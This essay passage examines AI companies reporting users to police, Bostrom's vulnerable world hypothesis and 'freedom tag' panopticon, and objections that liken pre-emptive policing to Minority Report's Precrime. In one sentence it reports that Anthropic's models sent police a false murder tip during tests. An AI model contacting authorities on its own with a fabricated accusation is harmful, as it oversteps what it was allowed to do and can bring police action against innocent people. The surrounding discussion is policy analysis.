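In the autumn of 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and later mentioned getting a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home after Anthropic reported the conversation, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), citing the arrest report, says that automated safety systems flagged the messages and people reviewed them before the police became involved. Anthropic had not yet confirmed the case. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) counts it as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

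Khan, who compared the Israeli and South Korean cases with Spielberg's film, writes that Claude itself flags violent users and alerts the authorities. In Florida, at least, people made the report. The difference matters because software can report a crime that never happened. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes an Anthropic report disclosing that the company's models sent the police a false tip during tests. A reviewer who reads the conversation first could catch such a mistake.

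A threat is also a different kind of evidence from a forecast. PredPol and the Chicago list infer what is likely now from what happened to other people or in other weeks. Someone who threatens a shooting is talking about her own plans. She may not mean it, but the threat is something she did, and the police can investigate it by questioning her and checking whether she has a gun.

The threat itself may already be a crime. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the woman faces a second-degree felony charge. In Florida, it is a second-degree felony to send a written threat to carry out a mass shooting if another person may see it. If this is the law behind the charge, the deputies arrested her for what she had written, which required no prediction. But she seems to have used Claude as a diary, and the sheriff's office would presumably never have heard of the threat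 without Anthropic. A court may have to decide whether "another person" may see a message to a chatbot when the only other people likely to see it are the company's reviewers.

Those reviewers are making predictions when they choose whom to report. Plenty of people write violent fiction or say furious things they do not mean, and a reviewer has to judge who is dangerous. The case for reporting is strongest where a company saw something worrying and did not report it. OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had considered telling the police but decided against it. Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the shooting, but the chance of preventing it would have justified a visit from an officer.

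That argument supports a visit much better than an arrest, and a company that reports a user does not control which follows. It can at least make its own reporting predictable. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary reports to the police within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. The other report was about a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

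## Bostrom's high-tech panopticon and the pre-crime objection

Police forecasts today concern burglaries, smuggling and shootings. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what capabilities the police would need if almost anyone could destroy a city. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

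Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept this recipe for "easy nukes" secret for long, because other people would have found it too. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Trying to get rid of all the world's glass, metal and batteries would have been hopeless.

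Deterrence would also have failed. In any large population, a few people would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves, perhaps from hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. Even the certainty of being caught would not stop them, so Greene's objection to pre-punishment, that it locks up people whom the ordinary threat of prison would have restrained, does not apply to them.

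Bostrom generalises from this example to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing highly illegal acts, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and human motives vary enough to include the apocalyptic residual. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

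Some of the dangers Bostrom describes come from states with an incentive to strike first, and better policing at home would do little about those. But he sees no general protection against weapons that anyone can make except preventive policing, meaning the capacity to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates this capacity with a vignette he calls the "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can replace it, as in most buildings and vehicles. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If the software detects suspicious activity, it sends the feed to a monitoring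 station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.

The officer may speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view. If that does not settle the matter, the officer can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. An arrest or other penalty follows only if the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings, which Bostrom expects to be rare. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

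Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) also refers to Orwell, and to the Stasi, the East German secret police, rather than to Dick.

The comparison with Precrime is weaker than it first looks, because a freedom officer responds to what someone is doing now. In Spielberg's film, the tag would show Howard Marks holding the scissors, but in Dick's story the software would have nothing to flag when Anderton's card appears. The officer also begins with a question or a warning, which Precrime never tried. If the wearer turns out to be mending a lamp, the officer learns that the software was wrong, so these checks could provide evidence about how accurate the software is.

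How long this difference would last depends on the weapon. Bostrom says states would have to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction, and that this is feasible only if the preparation takes long enough and looks different from innocent behaviour. If making a pathogen took a year of laboratory work, the police might have plenty to observe. With easy nukes, the preparation might only involve placing a battery beside some glass and metal, and it might be over in seconds. The police would then have to act before it began, on the basis of a purchase, a conversation or a suspicious mood. So the easier the weapon is to make, the more the panopticon would have to rely on forecasts, as Precrime does.

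The panopticon would also surveil all 8 billion people through the tags they wear, whereas Dick's Precrime agency does not make people wear cameras. This would be true even if the panopticon led to very few arrests, compared with the thousands of people Precrime locks up. Bostrom acknowledges that people who believe everything they do is on record may become bland and guarded, and that those with unpopular beliefs could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous.

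### Prison for a 1 per cent risk

In the same passage, Bostrom mentions what frightened states might attempt without universal monitoring. They could imprison anyone judged, on "some set of unreliable indicators", to have a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, or worse. He predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, but he does not recommend the policy.

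Pre-emptive incarceration is much closer to Precrime than the freedom tag is. The authorities would detain people on a forecast alone, before any preparation, and nobody would ask the prisoners to explain themselves or give them a chance to stop. Detention would remove the evidence that could show a forecast was wrong, as it does in Dick's camp. It is harsher than Precrime in one respect, because a government that jails people at a 1 per cent risk knows that most of them would not have committed a crime, whereas Anderton believes that nearly all his prisoners would have.

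A defender could again call this a quarantine, but the danger might never pass. Bostrom points out that if nobody can invent a defence against a destructive technology, the world may stay vulnerable permanently. The prisoners might then never be safe to release, whether or not they had intended any harm.

Bostrom also suggests two milder versions in his notes. The state might keep people under weak suspicion away from the equipment and materials they would need. This would be useless if the materials were as common as glass and batteries, but it could work well for a laboratory pathogen, and a wrongly suspected person would lose access to a laboratory rather than his freedom. Or the state might require freedom tags only for people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern", in place of prison. Such a list would resemble Chicago's, except that the people on it would be under constant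 surveillance instead of getting a visit from an officer. They could still show by their conduct that they were harmless, but the system would miss every plotter who was not on the list.

### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a world of 8 billion people contains 8,000 plotters. Suppose a test identifies 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 80 million innocent people, or roughly 10,000 innocents for each plotter. Such a test would be far better than anything police have for ordinary crime, but its ratio of innocents to plotters would still be about a hundred times higher than the one Bostrom thinks the public would accept.

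To reach a ratio of a hundred to one, the test could flag only about 792,000 innocent people, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. The same figure follows from his 1 per cent threshold. A random person's chance of being a plotter is one in a million, so the evidence against somebody must multiply that chance by about 10,000 to reach 1 per cent. Few facts about a person who has not yet done anything are likely to raise it that much, and anger, isolation and an interest in explosives are far too common to do so.

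A defender might answer that even imprisoning 10,000 innocent people for each real plotter is justified. If each plotter would kill a million people, about a hundred lives would be saved for every innocent person imprisoned. Eighty million prisoners are 1 per cent of humanity, while Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at 15 per cent dead. This is a serious argument if the numbers are right, and it shows how much the vulnerable world hypothesis, if true, would change the usual judgment about false positives.

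Researchers could measure the test's false-positive rate fairly easily, because almost everyone is innocent and the rate is therefore nearly the same as the share of people flagged. But to measure the share of plotters the test catches, they would need a good number of known plotters, and so far nobody has destroyed a city in the way Bostrom imagines. A test that jailed 80 million people and caught no plotters would therefore look much the same as one that worked, at least until a city was destroyed.

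The test would also miss 1 per cent of the plotters, leaving 80 people free. If each of them destroyed a city of 5 million, 400 million people would die, or 5 per cent of the world's population. That is below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so the policy would arguably have worked. But some weapons might need only one user to cause devastation, and catching 99 per cent of the plotters would achieve almost nothing against those. Bostrom describes, for example, a pathogen that a small team could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release.

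The same arithmetic applies to the panopticon, but its mistakes do less harm and officers can correct them. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people, and an officer who speaks to each of them clears all but 1 per cent. If the officer's mistakes are independent of the software's, only 1 innocent person in 10,000 remains under suspicion, which is the rate the prison policy would need. This would take a lot of work but would be possible. If every wearer set off one false alarm a year, there would be about 22 million a day. At five minutes each, resolving them would take about 230,000 officers on eight-hour shifts.

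In another note, Bostrom suggests an alternative to the officers. The software could send an anonymised video to a hundred random citizens, and if at least ten thought it suspicious, the authorities would receive it with the person's identity. This threshold is much lower than Precrime's, which requires two of the three precogs to agree before a man is condemned. It would be a terrible rule for deciding whom to jail, but it makes sense for deciding whom to look at more closely, since a missed plotter could destroy a city.

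### Who would control the system

Bostrom rejects waiting until a particular danger appears before building a surveillance system. A laboratory might publish a result and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon, leaving governments only hours or days to respond, while a reliable panopticon would take many years to build. He therefore discusses building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future government could turn against its own people, and that building it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on.

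Bostrom's main safeguard is "structured transparency". The system would work only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information they legitimately needed. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but he leaves open how likely it is in practice.

This would be a better check than the duplicate cards that Precrime sends to the Army, which give the Army no power to stop a wrongful arrest. Under structured transparency, an arrest or a search of the recordings could require the Army's consent, and Kaplan would have had a harder time getting the transcripts. However, limiting access to information can also hide mistakes. Anderton found out that the majority was an illusion only because he could listen to the tapes, so the accused would also need access to the evidence against him. No arrangement of permissions would help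 if all the parties wanted the same political opponents arrested.

Nielsen is more hopeful than most critics. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. He is encouraged that past surveillance has been badly designed, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. Most of it has had little outside oversight and has rarely divided the work among people with different motives. He also observes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical East German, yet such companies have done surprisingly little harm. However, Apple cannot arrest him, and the operators of a panopticon could.

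Bostrom also responds to the danger of abuse by arguing that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a reckless one in a crisis, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. But he concedes in a note that even a well-run system might inspire imitators that lack its democratic safeguards.

The system would also be difficult to keep to its original purpose. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as blowing up a city. Yet he also suggests that the panopticon could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. A government that bought it expecting those savings would have a strong reason to use it against theft and tax evasion, the subject of most of Precrime's cards.

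### Whether more surveillance would make the world safer

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that repression could create the people surveillance is supposed to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and increases the apocalyptic residual. He would rather reduce radicalisation and map future technologies, so that researchers could recognise the black balls and leave them in the urn.

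Bostrom's reasoning suggests that this effect would have to be large to matter much. He estimates that halving the residual would lower the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastating civilization would take one such person or many thousands. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the residual changes the outcome only when the number of people needed falls between the residual's old and new sizes. Those sizes differ by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which is 5 to 10 per cent of a range three to six orders wide. Doubling the residual should therefore add about as much risk as halving it removes.

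If repression multiplied the residual by ten, the effect would be more serious, since the residual would then cover a sixth to a third of the same range. Ćirković cites a novel and some scholarship on totalitarian ideology as support but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The vicious circle he describes seems most dangerous when the surveillance system is half-built, because it is then extensive enough to make enemies but not to stop them.

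In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp question the whole field of existential risk studies and see Bostrom's proposal as an example of its dangers. In a later version, they argue that governments often use emergencies to escape democratic control, and that human extinction would be the perfect excuse. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and they point out that those who control surveillance, such as powerful states and large technology firms, often create the dangerous technologies themselves. They would instead take bans more seriously, citing a 1976 treaty that seems to have curbed research into weather modification as a weapon.

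The American record is relevant but largely inconclusive, because no existing programme resembles one in which everyone wears a camera around their neck. The objection about who controls the system is harder to answer. Freedom officers would watch ordinary citizens, but they might not be allowed to inspect a state laboratory that was secretly working on a black ball.

Defenders of Bostrom object that Cremer and Kemp treat a conditional argument as a plan. Bostrom says that his reasoning gives only a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the panopticon, accepts this reading. The reading is clearly right, and Cremer and Kemp go too far when they call extreme policing and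 surveillance his "preferred solution". But they are right that he wrote for policymakers as well as philosophers. His article opens with a box of policy implications, and a popular version from 2021 told people with influence over policing that fundamental changes might be the only way to stabilise civilization, a tentative claim that a hurried official could easily mistake for a firm one.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, have a more general worry about the language of security. They distinguish a specific threat, such as a man with a bomb, which ends when the police stop him, from a risk, which is a condition that makes future harm possible. There is always another risk, so governments that treat risks as threats can justify exceptional powers indefinitely, and whoever holds those powers decides what "humanity" needs protection from. Ćirković thinks this misunderstands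 Bostrom, whose measures become more severe only as the danger grows. That describes Bostrom's argument fairly but leaves open who would measure the danger, and the officials who ran the system would have an interest in judging it to be large.

Hobson and Corry write that Bostrom's ideas lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing". This comes close to calling them pre-crime, but they don't use that word about the panopticon or compare it with *Minority Report*, and neither do Cremer and Kemp, Ćirković or Nielsen. These critics mostly object to surveillance and the concentration of power, which are not what is wrong with Precrime. They pay little attention to the pre-emptive incarceration that Bostrom mentions in passing, which resembles Precrime much more closely.
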